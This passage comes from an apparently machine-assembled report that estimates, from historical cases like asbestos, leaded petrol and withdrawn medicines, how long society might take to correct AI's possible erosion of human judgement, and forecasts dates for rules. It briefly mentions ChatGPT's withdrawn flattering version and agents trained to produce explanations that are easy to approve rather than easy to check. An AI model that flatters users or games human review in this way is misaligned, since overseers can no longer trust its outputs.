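| Asbestos (UK) | About 1880 | 1898 | 1930 | 1931 | About 1985 | 87 |
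| Leaded petrol (US) | 1923 | 1922 | About 1990 | 1924 | 1976–1980 | 54–58 |
| Tobacco (US) | Early 1900s | 1939 | 1964 | 1965 | About 1990 | 51 |
| Vinyl chloride (US) | 1930s | 1949 | 1974 | 1974 | 1975 | 26 |
| CFCs | 1930s | 1974 | 1987 | 1975 | About 1989 | 15 |
| Pilots' manual flying | 1970s | 1980 | About 2014 | 2013 | None | More than 46 |
| Social media and teenagers | 2004 | 2011 | None | 2021 | None | More than 15 |

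Some of these dates are debatable. The first binding rules on leaded petrol were city bans that soon lapsed, and the federal rule came only in 1973. The evidence on pilots' skills may not yet satisfy most specialists.

For the five corrected harms, the lag divides into three intervals (in years, using 1978 as the end date for lead):

| Case | Warning to strong evidence | Strong evidence to first rule | First rule to correction |
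|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 32 | 1 | 54 |
| Leaded petrol | 68 | −66 | 54 |
| Tobacco | 25 | 1 | 25 |
| Vinyl chloride | 25 | 0 | 1 |
| CFCs | 13 | −12 | 14 |
| **Median** | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| **Range** | 13 to 68 | −66 to 1 | 1 to 54 |

A negative number means that the rule came before the proof. (The interval before the warning ran from less than zero for leaded petrol to about 40 years for CFCs, but several start dates are too vague for a useful median.)

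In each of these cases, the first rule came no later than about a year after strong evidence. Much of the delay came afterwards, because the first rules were usually weak. They included factory rules that inspectors hardly enforced, warnings on cigarette packets, and bans in a few cities. The date of the first rule is therefore a poor guide to when the harm will decrease.

The median correction lag of 51 years is fairly robust. Counting the vinyl chloride lag from the first cancer warning in 1970 shortens that lag to five years but leaves the median unchanged. Adding the two uncorrected harms doesn't change the median much either. It would be about 46 years for all seven harms if both were corrected tomorrow, and about 56 if both went uncorrected for another century.

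The lag to the first binding rule is much less certain. Its median across the seven cases is 25 years, with a range of 1 to 33, but the median falls to 10 years if the lag for vinyl chloride is counted from 1970.

Figures from the United Nations Environment Programme look similar. *Time lags in environmental governance* reports that global action came 13 years after the first scientific publication for the ozone layer, 55 to 58 years after it for PCBs, DDT and mercury, and up to a century after it for climate change. *Ecotoxicology in the Context of Biodiversity Loss* describes delays of years to several decades in four cases of chemicals harming wildlife, including the painkiller diclofenac, which poisoned vultures. But these are also well-known disasters, so they may be unusual in the same way as the seven cases.

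### What 462 medicines add

Medicines provide a much larger sample. Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson (2016), in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, searched regulators' records, reference books and journals for every medicine that companies or regulators had withdrawn because of side effects. The median gap between the first published report of the side effect and the medicine's first withdrawal in any country was 6 years, and the middle half of the gaps ran from 1 to 15 years.

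These figures also show what to expect when a harm has already gone uncorrected for some time. After 6 years, half of the medicines were still on sale everywhere. After 15 years, a quarter were. So for a medicine that had lasted 6 years:

chance of lasting more than 15 years = 25% ÷ 50% = 50%

median further wait = 15 − 6 = 9 years

The further wait was longer than the 6 years at the start, which means the yearly chance of withdrawal fell over time. This was probably because the clearest cases were withdrawn first, leaving medicines that doctors valued or whose side effects were harder to prove.

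A few drugs took far longer. *List of medicinal products withdrawn because of adverse drug reactions*, the data behind the study, includes barbital, a sleeping drug. The first report of harm appeared in 1913, and Italy withdrew the drug in 1971. By contrast, the painkiller benoxaprofen was withdrawn worldwide in 1982, the same year as the first report of harm.

It is unclear whether withdrawals have become faster. For medicines launched after 1960, the median gap between the first report and withdrawal was only 3 years. More than 80% of withdrawals from 1985 onwards (apparently grouped by launch date) came within five years of the first report, compared with just over half of all 462 withdrawals. (That last figure doesn't quite fit the overall median of 6 years.) But Onakpoya and colleagues found no consistent shortening of the gap over time.

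Some of the apparent improvement must come from how the data were collected. The last withdrawal in the study was in 2013, so a medicine whose harm was first reported in 2005 could appear only if it was withdrawn within eight years. Medicines that would take longer to withdraw were still on sale, so they were not included.

Withdrawals were faster when the harm was more serious or more obvious:

| Medicines | Number | First report to first withdrawal |
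|---|---|---|
| All withdrawn for side effects | 462 | Median 6 years, middle half 1 to 15 |
| Those launched after 1960 | 286 | Median 3 years, middle half 0 to 8 |
| Linked to deaths and launched after 1950 | 81 | 38% within one year, 53% within two |
| Withdrawn worldwide | 40 | Median 1 year, full range 0 to 43 |

The figures on deaths come from *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2015). They are not strictly comparable with the others because they measure time from the first reported death, which may come years after the first sign of a milder side effect. Even so, 47% of these medicines stayed on sale everywhere for more than two years after someone linked them to a death.

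The average delay before action was 13 years for deaths from overdoses, compared with 4 years for deaths at normal doses. The overdose group included only 12 medicines, but the difference is plausible because regulators may hesitate to remove a product that is reasonably safe when used as intended. Makers of AI tools could make a similar argument about their own products.

A first withdrawal usually falls far short of effective correction. Of the 462 medicines, 39% left the market in only one country and 9% left it worldwide. The list includes aspirin and codeine, which are still in wide use. The first recorded death from the painkiller metamizole was in 1952, but Norway and Sweden did not withdraw it until 1974. Sweden allowed it back in 1995 and withdrew it again in 1999.

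The six-year median is therefore best compared with the 25 years that the seven cases took to reach a first binding rule. Even on that comparison, the medicines were withdrawn about four times as fast. Medicine regulators already have the power to remove a product, and they often use it on limited evidence. In 71% of withdrawals, they or the companies relied on reports of individual patients.

Phasing out a harmful chemical in the European Union takes about as long, even after officials have accepted the danger. *Rationale for Environmental Hygiene towards global protection of fetuses and young children* finds that an average of seven years passes between officials identifying a substance as being of very high concern and its phase-out. The average rose from 6.5 years for substances identified in 2008–2010 to 7.7 years for those identified in 2011–2013.

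### Which way the biases run

The seven cases probably make correction look slower than it usually is. Historians and campaigners tend to write about a harm because it went on for so long. Suppose that half of all harms last 5 years and half last 50, and that the chance of somebody writing a history is proportional to how long the harm lasted. The share of histories about slow cases would then be:

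50 ÷ (50 + 5) ≈ 91%

The set includes vinyl chloride and CFCs to counter this bias, but two fast cases out of seven may still be too few. The European Environment Agency, which published the best-known collection of slow cases, also found some quick ones. Its *More or less precaution?* counts five precautionary actions among its 34 case studies, and describes three harms that regulators acted on promptly after only four to seven striking cases: vinyl chloride, the hormone DES, and DBCP, a pesticide that lowered men's sperm counts.

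Hindsight also lengthens the lags. Once a harm is proven, people search the archives for earlier hints and usually find some. For example, the medicines list measures the lag for DES from 1971, when doctors reported the rare cancers in patients' daughters, to the first withdrawal two years later. Measuring from the unfavourable trials of 1953 instead makes the lag 20 years.

Most collections leave out uncorrected (censored) cases, which biases the estimates in the opposite direction. This hardly affects the median for the seven cases but matters more for medicines. All 462 medicines were eventually withdrawn somewhere, so the data exclude harmful ones that have never been withdrawn anywhere.

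False alarms have no correction date, so they can't appear in a table of lags. The table can therefore show how long correction takes only when the warning is right. Most reports of side effects do not end in withdrawal, and fewer than 2% of the medicines that US regulators approved between 1950 and 2011 later left the market. Leaving out false alarms doesn't distort the lag for real harms, but it makes governments look slower to act than they are, because some false alarms led to very fast action, such as the 1976 swine flu vaccinations.

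A typical harm probably takes less than 51 years to correct. A harm like AI's effect on judgement would probably take more than six, because no regulator is responsible for monitoring it and no single decision could take its source off the market.

### A forecast for AI

The dates below are this report's own calculation from these lags, not a published forecast. They apply only if AI does weaken skill or judgement enough to matter, and they do not yet account for how AI differs from the older cases. Each lag is counted from August 2025, when the Polish colonoscopy study appeared.

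**A narrow binding rule** here means one in the European Union, China or the United States that is aimed mainly at AI's effects on skill or reasoning, even if it covers only one group, such as schoolchildren. About 16 months have passed without one. At the same point, roughly 73% of the medicines were still on sale everywhere, and after 15 years 25% were. The chance that a medicine's first withdrawal came within 15 years, given that it had not come in the first 16 months, was therefore:

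1 − (25 ÷ 73) ≈ 66%

Of the seven cases, six took longer than 16 months to reach a first binding rule, and two of those six (33%) had one within 15 years. Giving both sources equal weight, the chance of a rule by August 2040 is:

(66% + 33%) ÷ 2 ≈ 50%

The same method gives about a 25% chance of correction by 2032 and a 75% chance by the early 2050s. Equal weighting is a judgement. Someone who thinks AI is more like a medicine than like asbestos would put the middle date at about 2036, and someone who thinks the opposite would put it at about 2051.

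**A professional standard** means that a major profession, such as medicine or accounting, formally expects its members to practise or take tests regularly without AI. The past cases offer only four rough comparisons, all of them official advice or voluntary limits:

- The limit on lead in petrol came 4 years after the first warning.
- The US Surgeon General's advisory on social media came after 12 years.
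- The Royal College of Physicians' report on smoking came after 23 years.
- The FAA's alert on manual flying came after 33 years.

Correction would come in 2029 if it were as fast as in the quickest of these cases, and in 2043 if it took the median time of about 18 years. A date in between, about 2035, seems reasonable because institutions such as the STOC conference have so far reacted to AI faster than the median.

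**Effective correction** typically came 25 years after the first rule, so a first rule on AI in 2040 would mean effective correction in 2065. If the rule came early, in 2032, and enforcement was as quick as it was for CFCs (14 years), correction would come in 2046. If the rule came in 2052 and enforcement took the typical 25 years, correction would come in 2077.

| | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
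| Professional standard | 2029 | 2035 | 2043 |
| Narrow binding rule | 2032 | 2040 | 2052 |
| Effective correction | 2046 | 2065 | 2077 |

These estimates are less precise than the single years suggest. There is about an even chance that the true date for the binding rule falls between the early and late estimates. The ranges for the other two dates rest more on judgement. Correction could also come much later. A rule made in 2052 that worked as slowly as the British asbestos rules would not correct the harm until 2106.

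The first rule adopted anywhere would also leave most of the world's people unprotected at first. New Zealand began to reduce the lead in its petrol 14 years after the first American moves to do so, as Wilson and Horrocks point out, even though the same research was available in both countries.

### Starting the clock in 1983, 2023 or 2025

People could reasonably date the first warning about AI earlier. Bainbridge explained in 1983 how automation wears away the skills of the people who supervise it. In 2023 New York City's schools blocked ChatGPT, and the Turkish pupils took part in the mathematics trial. Simply adding the median lags to each starting year gives:

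| Median lag | From 1983 | From 2023 | From 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First binding rule, medicines (6 years) | 1989 | 2029 | 2031 |
| Professional standard (18 years) | 2001 | 2041 | 2043 |
| First binding rule, seven cases (25 years) | 2008 | 2048 | 2050 |
| Effective correction, five cases (51 years) | 2034 | 2074 | 2076 |

The estimate changes little whether we count from 2023 or 2025, and even less after we allow for the time that has already passed without a rule. A medicine still on the market after nearly four years of warnings typically had more time left there than one still on the market after 16 months. With this correction, the medicine data give a middle date of about 2036 for either starting year.

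Counting from 1983 changes the estimates greatly. On that count, AI has already gone longer without a binding rule than any of the seven cases did. At the median lag, a rule would have come in 2008, long before ChatGPT existed. The median lag to effective correction gives 2034, but that is too optimistic because 43 years have already passed, and only three of the five corrected harms lasted longer than that. Their lags of 51, 56 and 87 years would put effective correction in 2034, 2039 and 2070.

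The later dates are more consistent with when the other clocks start. Needleman and Gee report that Dioscorides, a physician in Nero's army, wrote in the first century that lead "makes the mind give way". If a warning about the general danger were enough to start the clock, the lag for leaded petrol would be about 1,900 years. That clock starts in 1922, when somebody first warned about lead in petrol. The equivalent warnings about AI, with data on what people could do without it, came in 2024 and 2025.

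## Which lessons apply to AI and which do not

Most of the problems that hid earlier harms also make it hard to tell whether AI is weakening human judgement, although researchers can now run experiments much faster. There may also be a new problem, because if AI does weaken judgement, people may become worse at noticing the decline.

### Warning signs that people missed before

Six problems that delayed correction in the past apply to AI to different degrees:

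| Problem | Earlier example | Does it apply to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| No measurements from before exposure | Nobody had counted how often pilots flew by hand | Yes, for most professional skills |
| Too few unexposed people for comparison | Kehoe's Mexican villagers also carried lead | Increasingly |
| Attention only to extreme harm | Lead researchers looked for convulsions | Largely |
| Producers control the research | The lead industry did so for about 40 years | Partly |
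| Nobody follows up on advice | A committee's call in 1926 for more lead research | Sometimes |
| Good average results hide a loss | Air accidents fell while pilots got rustier | Yes |

Some measurements predate generative AI. *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?* (Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi, 2026) uses a US database to track the abilities, skills and knowledge that jobs required from 2011 to 2025. But a job's requirements do not show how well people could meet them.

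Comparison groups are already getting harder to find. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found that experienced programmers took about 20% longer with AI in early 2025, although Fortune reports that they had expected to be faster. METR began a larger trial that August, but by February 2026 it considered the new data unreliable, mainly because more programmers were refusing to join a study that would make them work without AI (METR, 2026). It thought their absence probably made AI look less helpful than it was.

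The same kind of refusal could hide a loss of skill. Suppose that 30 programmers out of 100 have become 20% slower without AI and the other 70 have not changed. The average loss is 6%. If 20 of the 30 refuse to take part, the study finds a loss of only:

(10 × 20%) ÷ 80 = 2.5%

Small effects are also easy to dismiss. In *Science for precautionary decision-making*, a chapter of the second *Late lessons* volume, Grandjean warns that people often mistake a statistically non-significant result for evidence of safety. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial could be misread this way, because it was too small to rule out a considerable loss of skill.

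AI companies have much less control over research than the lead industry had. University and hospital teams did much of the research on AI's effects on skill, and some research with company involvement has reported harm. Anthropic published the experiment in which programmers learned less with AI. The survey linking confidence in AI to less critical thinking came from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft. Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, according to *People Who Entrust Tasks to AI Are Losing Critical Thinking Skills* (Al-Sibai, 2025). But companies choose which of their own findings to publish. Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that academic AI researchers tend to follow the industry's priorities because the industry has most of the money, computers and talent.

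Public funding does not guarantee attention to harm either. Over about two decades, the European Union spent about 3% of a €28.5 billion research budget for nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology on their possible hazards, according to the European Environment Agency. Asking for research does not always produce it. In 2006 US regulators listed 13 important chemicals that lacked basic safety data. Grandjean found that the list had not led to more research by 2011, and that the 13 chemicals together appeared in journal articles 352 times between 2000 and 2009, compared with 8,926 times for lead.

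Good average results are probably the most misleading sign for AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles before, during and after a period in which they could ask an AI for help. Afterwards, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 puzzles correctly per minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. This may be because weaker solvers asked for help more often. But the AI users' scores with help also overstated what they could do alone afterwards, by an average of 0.22 puzzles per minute.

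Averages can also hide who benefits. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the juniors' drafting more than the seniors', but on a later task without AI, the seniors showed most of the benefit and the juniors showed no gain on average. A firm that measured only the assisted drafts would have wrongly concluded that its juniors were learning fastest.

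### The twelve lessons

The 2001 *Late lessons* volume ends with twelve lessons from its case studies. Some, such as those on long-term monitoring and on keeping regulators independent of interested parties, address the problems above. A few others are particularly relevant to AI.

One lesson that applies to AI is to check what happens under real conditions. An AI tutor that gives only hints may work well in a trial but do much less good when pupils can open another chatbot that gives answers. A rule requiring a person to approve an AI agent's actions is also weaker if that person is too tired or busy to read them.

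Another lesson, to use the knowledge of ordinary people as well as specialists, applies to AI only up to a point. An asbestos worker could see that his colleagues were dying, but pilots did not notice that their own flying had got worse. Users' complaints can suggest what to test, but they are a poor substitute for testing.

The European Environment Agency also recommends diverse and adaptable technologies, with fewer "monopolies" like those of asbestos and CFCs, so that an unpleasant surprise does less damage. A hospital could follow this advice by keeping some procedures free of AI. It would then have doctors who could work without AI, and a comparison group if anyone suspected harm.

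The last lesson is to avoid "paralysis by analysis" by acting when there are reasonable grounds for concern. How much proof to require is a political choice that depends on the cost of being wrong in either direction. If a measure costs *C* and would prevent a loss of *L*, it is worth taking when the probability *p* that the harm is real satisfies:

*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

Suppose that a gradual loss of skill would cost a hospital £1 million. If regular practice without AI could prevent the loss for £50,000, it would be worthwhile if there was more than a 5% chance that the harm was real. Giving up AI altogether, at a cost of £800,000 in lost benefits, would be worthwhile only if that chance exceeded 80%. The present evidence on doctors' skills could therefore justify practice sessions without justifying a ban. The European Environment Agency warns that too much precaution can sacrifice useful inventions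 and research.

### What could speed correction up

Researchers can test some effects of AI in minutes, whereas lung cancer typically took decades to appear. They can also test remedies quickly. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two experiments, with about 3,200 people in total, in which a brief warning reduced the effect of AI persuasion by about 46%. But an experiment of a few minutes cannot detect a harm that takes years to build up. The 1925 study of leaded petrol was also quick, and it missed the effect on children.

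Companies also have detailed records of exposure. Needleman had to collect milk teeth to estimate how much lead a child had taken in, while AI companies automatically record how often people use a chatbot and what they ask it. These records would be better than surveys, since *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that people underestimate how often AI is used for simple tasks and overestimate the time and effort it saves. But the records do not show what users can do alone, and outsiders rarely get access to them.

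A company can change an AI product quickly, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the flattering version of ChatGPT, and no chemical remains in the environment afterwards. But users may not welcome the change. *When AI performs, what remains?* cites research in which adding extra steps made people less likely to rely too much on an AI's recommendations but also made them like the system less.

Finally, people may be able to relearn a skill, whereas lead can permanently damage a child's brain. One study of pilots suggested that they could recover much of their proficiency after a few minutes' practice. This is less encouraging for people who never had the skill. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, 2025) warns that trainee doctors may miss the difficult cases through which they would have learned to make independent decisions. The policy researcher Brent Orrell, cited in Work Shift, argues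 that AI is also eliminating the entry-level jobs in which graduates used to gain experience. If both happen for long enough, fewer people will be left to teach the skill.

### What could slow it down

AI has spread much faster than leaded petrol, which took more than a decade to reach 70% of the American market. Chalkidis and Søgaard cite estimates that more than a billion people already use generative AI, less than four years after ChatGPT's release. Schools and employers are reorganising their work around AI before long-term studies can finish. This will make the technology harder to change later, as Collingridge predicted.

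The technology itself also changes during a study. Tetraethyl lead was the same chemical in 1923 and 1973, but the Turkish pupils used a model that was already old when many people read about the trial. A company can reply that its newest model is different. This is a serious objection to a study of how often AI makes mistakes, but a weaker one when the harm comes from getting answers without effort, since a better model may only make that easier.

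Any harm AI does to human judgement also lacks a distinctive sign like the rare cancer among vinyl chloride workers. Poor reasoning and teachers' complaints about their pupils were both common long before AI.

Competition also discourages caution. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), 340 people completed a simplified race to develop AI, and falling behind made players more likely to choose unsafe development. An online game is weak evidence about governments or large companies, but the incentive exists outside the game. A company that makes its chatbot give fewer direct answers may lose users to a rival, and a country that restricts AI at work may worry about losing business to its neighbours. Common rules can reduce this problem, which is partly why DuPont came to support limits on CFCs.

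Employers face a similar temptation. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that a firm that replaces staff with AI may keep up its output but lose the ability to recover from an unusual failure, and discover the loss only when such a failure occurs. The paper does not measure how often this happens, but the cost of keeping people in practice is easier to see in a budget than the benefit.

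AI's advantages mostly shorten the time it takes to detect a harm and identify its cause, while competition and entrenchment mostly lengthen the time it takes to choose a remedy and make it work. In several past cases, much of the delay came after the first rule, so fast experiments may save less time than one might hope.

### A harm that weakens its own detection

The argument that AI differs fundamentally from lead or tobacco goes roughly like this:

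1. People use their judgement to notice mistakes, including a decline in their own abilities.
2. Heavy reliance on AI weakens that judgement, or stops it from developing.
3. Users therefore notice fewer of the AI's mistakes and less of their own decline.
4. Scientists and regulators also rely on AI, so they become worse at detecting the harm too.
5. The more serious the harm becomes, the less likely anyone is to correct it.

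*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) similarly argues that the most neglected AI failures "weaken the human and institutional mechanisms that would have caught errors". It also describes a "calibration debt", in which people's reliance on AI grows faster than the evidence justifies because AI usually works and serious failures are rare. The paper presents a conceptual framework and contains no new data.

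Some evidence supports the third step. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this effect even when the advice was wrong and people had an incentive to be accurate. Someone who does not realise they are unsure has little reason to check. Žnidarič and colleagues also cite studies reporting small to moderate declines in people's awareness of their own thinking when they routinely hand work to AI.

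*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes research in which AI raised people's scores on a logical reasoning test by about 3 points, but they overestimated their scores by about 4 points. People often overrate themselves without AI, so this does not show that AI made their self-assessment worse.

In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), 27% of participants said they had become better at spotting misinformation when they had actually become worse. That sounds alarming, but it could happen largely by chance. If half the participants felt they had improved, half had got worse, and the two were unrelated, the share in both groups would be:

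50% × 50% = 25%

Two philosophers suggest why a decline might be hard for the people affected to notice. Lange points out that a human expert may hesitate or show doubt, while an AI gives few such signals, so people who get most of their information through AI may not realise when it has become unreliable. Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, argues that people learn to value a skill by practising it, so those who never get beyond a shallow level may not know what they are missing.

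The fourth step has the least support. None of these studies tested whether AI has made scientists or regulators worse at detecting harm. AI researchers have largely neglected deskilling, but this doesn't show that they have lost the ability to study it. Chalkidis and Søgaard's explanations for the neglect are mostly about money, regulation and the difficulty of measurement.

Even if all the steps are right, the result may be a delay rather than a permanent trap. Suppose an effective correction has a 5% chance of happening each year. The median wait is then about 13.5 years. If weaker judgement reduces the yearly chance to 4%, the median wait rises to about 17 years. But if the yearly chance starts at 5% and falls by a tenth every year, there is only about a 40% chance that correction ever comes. The fifth step therefore needs evidence that detection would keep getting worse, and no such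 evidence exists yet.

Lead is a useful comparison because it lowered people's intelligence without preventing scientists from discovering the harm. Patterson and Needleman, who helped to expose it, both grew up while American cars were burning leaded petrol. The average loss of intelligence was small enough that many people could still do excellent research, and it took only a few of them to expose the harm. The main obstacles to the science were the industry's control of research and Kehoe's contaminated control groups.

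The comparison with lead is limited because AI can also do scientists' work for them. If researchers ask AI to choose their questions, analyse their data and review each other's papers, its mistakes could enter the research directly, even if the researchers' own abilities have not declined. Mitchell and colleagues see a related danger in training AI agents on tired users' approvals, because the agents may learn to produce explanations that are easy to approve rather than easy to check.

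AI may also help people detect harm. It can search far more records than a human team and look for small changes in performance. A second AI could watch for signs that a user has stopped checking the first one's work, and would help most if it made different mistakes from the first. Someone would still have to decide what to look for and whether to believe the result.

The simplest defence is to use tests that do not depend on users' own sense of how alert they are. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an AI's output to see whether people catch them, and checking whether reviewers spend less and less time on each decision while approving just as many. But both methods involve watching people at work, and an employer could use the results to punish staff, who would then have a reason to game the tests.

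Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to AI agents, just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that search engines return results for users to judge, whereas agents carry out long series of actions that users have to follow and authorise. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but not to rule it out.

### Whether losing a skill is a harm

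All this assumes that losing a skill matters. The essay *No, AI won't deskill students* argues that the worry is really about losing a capacity people still need. Losing the ability to do a job by hand may be no worse than forgetting how to saddle a horse if a reliable tool can do the job.

Calculators are the usual example of a tool feared to weaken a skill. In 1986 Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies and found that using calculators alongside ordinary teaching generally did not harm pupils' arithmetic on paper, and often improved it. The exception was sustained use at about the age of nine or ten, when children were still learning basic arithmetic. The fear was therefore mostly wrong for older pupils, but the exception resembles the recent findings on people who use AI as they learn.

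A more ambitious argument for relying on tools is that the mind can extend beyond the brain, as Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed in 1998. They imagined Otto, a man with memory loss who writes everything in a notebook he always carries. They argued that if he consults and trusts the notebook as other people do their memories, it is part of his mind. By the same reasoning, a person who always has a good AI available may have gained abilities overall, even if their unaided brain can do less.

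Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026) accept much of this view in *AI as Part of Self*. They say that people have always reorganised their thinking around tools such as writing, and that the danger is handing work over without deciding what humans should keep doing. Otto's notebook contains only what he wrote in it, but they think generative AI differs from earlier tools because it can weigh evidence and recommend what to do, as well as store information or calculate.

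Ferdman separates ordinary skills from core human capacities. Losing the ability to weave baskets or write code may do no harm, because it frees people to learn other things. But she argues that becoming worse at reasoning, creating, caring for others or persevering with something difficult does harm people, because exercising these capacities is part of a good life. Climbing Everest, for example, gives a person something that a helicopter ride to the top does not. On this view, even a perfectly reliable AI could do harm by leaving people with too little to work out for themselves.

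This argument will not persuade someone who values thinking only for its results, and it does not show that AI users exercise their capacities less overall. A scientist who no longer writes routine code, for example, may spend the time thinking harder about the experiment. Ferdman also cites several of the surveys on critical thinking that cannot establish cause.

Judgement should also be treated differently from arithmetic for a more practical reason. People who rely on a calculator can still judge whether the answer is plausible and whether they asked the right question. If they hand over their judgement to an AI too, they are less able to tell whether it deserves their trust. Rousse and Scapini (2026) think a new kind of expert may be able to check work they could not do themselves. This seems possible, since a good editor need not be a good novelist. But they warn that AI seems to be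 eroding the entry-level work where people have usually developed that judgement.

### Asbestos, forever chemicals and tobacco

Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, compared machine learning to asbestos in a talk at Harvard Medical School. He said it was everywhere although nobody had deliberately installed it, and that people might regret its hidden effects "after it's already too hard to get it all out", according to HealthExec's *Some experts are seriously wary of AI in healthcare*. The Berkman Klein Center (2020), which he directed, notes that he was worried about medical software that is easily fooled. In one demonstration, small changes to a picture of a cat made Google's software label it as guacamole.

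Zittrain's comparison with asbestos works well for how hard AI is to remove, because a hospital may not know which of its systems contain it. The comparison works less well for the harm. Asbestos fibres stay in the lungs and can cause cancer decades after exposure ends, whereas a supplier can update faulty software in a day. Zittrain was also talking about machines' mistakes, not a loss of human judgement.

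"Forever chemicals", or PFAS, are long-lasting synthetic chemicals used in products such as raincoats and food packaging. The essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* recounts how toxicologists at DuPont found in about 1961 that low doses seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company suppressed the evidence, and public research took decades to catch up. *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* (2025), a Center for Humane Technology podcast with the environmental lawyer Rob Bilott, uses the same history to discuss slow, invisible harms from AI.

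The essay is most useful on how governments measure risk. In 1983 an American scientific committee recommended separating the question of how harmful something is from the question of how much harm to accept. Otherwise, officials can present a political choice as a scientific finding. Estimates of harm often depend on an assumption about low doses. Kehoe assumed that lead was harmless below a threshold, while Patterson thought that harm increased gradually. Nobody knows whether AI use is harmless below some threshold, so a regulator would have to state its assumption.

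The essay also describes the comparison as imperfect. Small changes can greatly alter an AI model's safety, and restricting what a chatbot says raises free speech questions that limiting a chemical does not. PFAS also persist in people's bodies, while lost skill may return with practice.

The tobacco comparison is about companies' behaviour. In *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, an article for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that tobacco companies cast doubt on existing evidence, whereas AI companies draw attention to the possibility that AI will destroy civilisation. He says this makes present harms such as discrimination look minor and suggests that only the companies can control what they have built. He points out that European leaders adopted the language of extinction in 2023 and later weakened much of the AI Act.

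The timing fits Kayser-Bril's theory but does not prove it. Elon Musk and some other executives signed a letter in March 2023 calling for a pause in AI development, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not. Many signatories were academics with no AI company to protect. Kayser-Bril also says that earlier government documents never listed the collapse of society among AI's risks. Yet a 2016 White House report discussed the fear that machines might escape human control, and concluded that it should have little effect on policy at the time.

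There is also some direct evidence against the idea that distant risks distract people from immediate ones. In experiments published in 2025 with more than 10,000 people, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that reading about existential risk from AI did not reduce people's worry about AI's immediate harms. Politicians and journalists may react differently from the public, so Kayser-Bril could still be right about them.

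His article contains no internal company documents, and he thinks a secret agreement like the one tobacco companies made at the Plaza Hotel is unlikely. Courts could establish what those companies had done largely because the courts obtained such documents. Without similar evidence about AI, it is hard to tell a strategy of distraction from a sincere fear.
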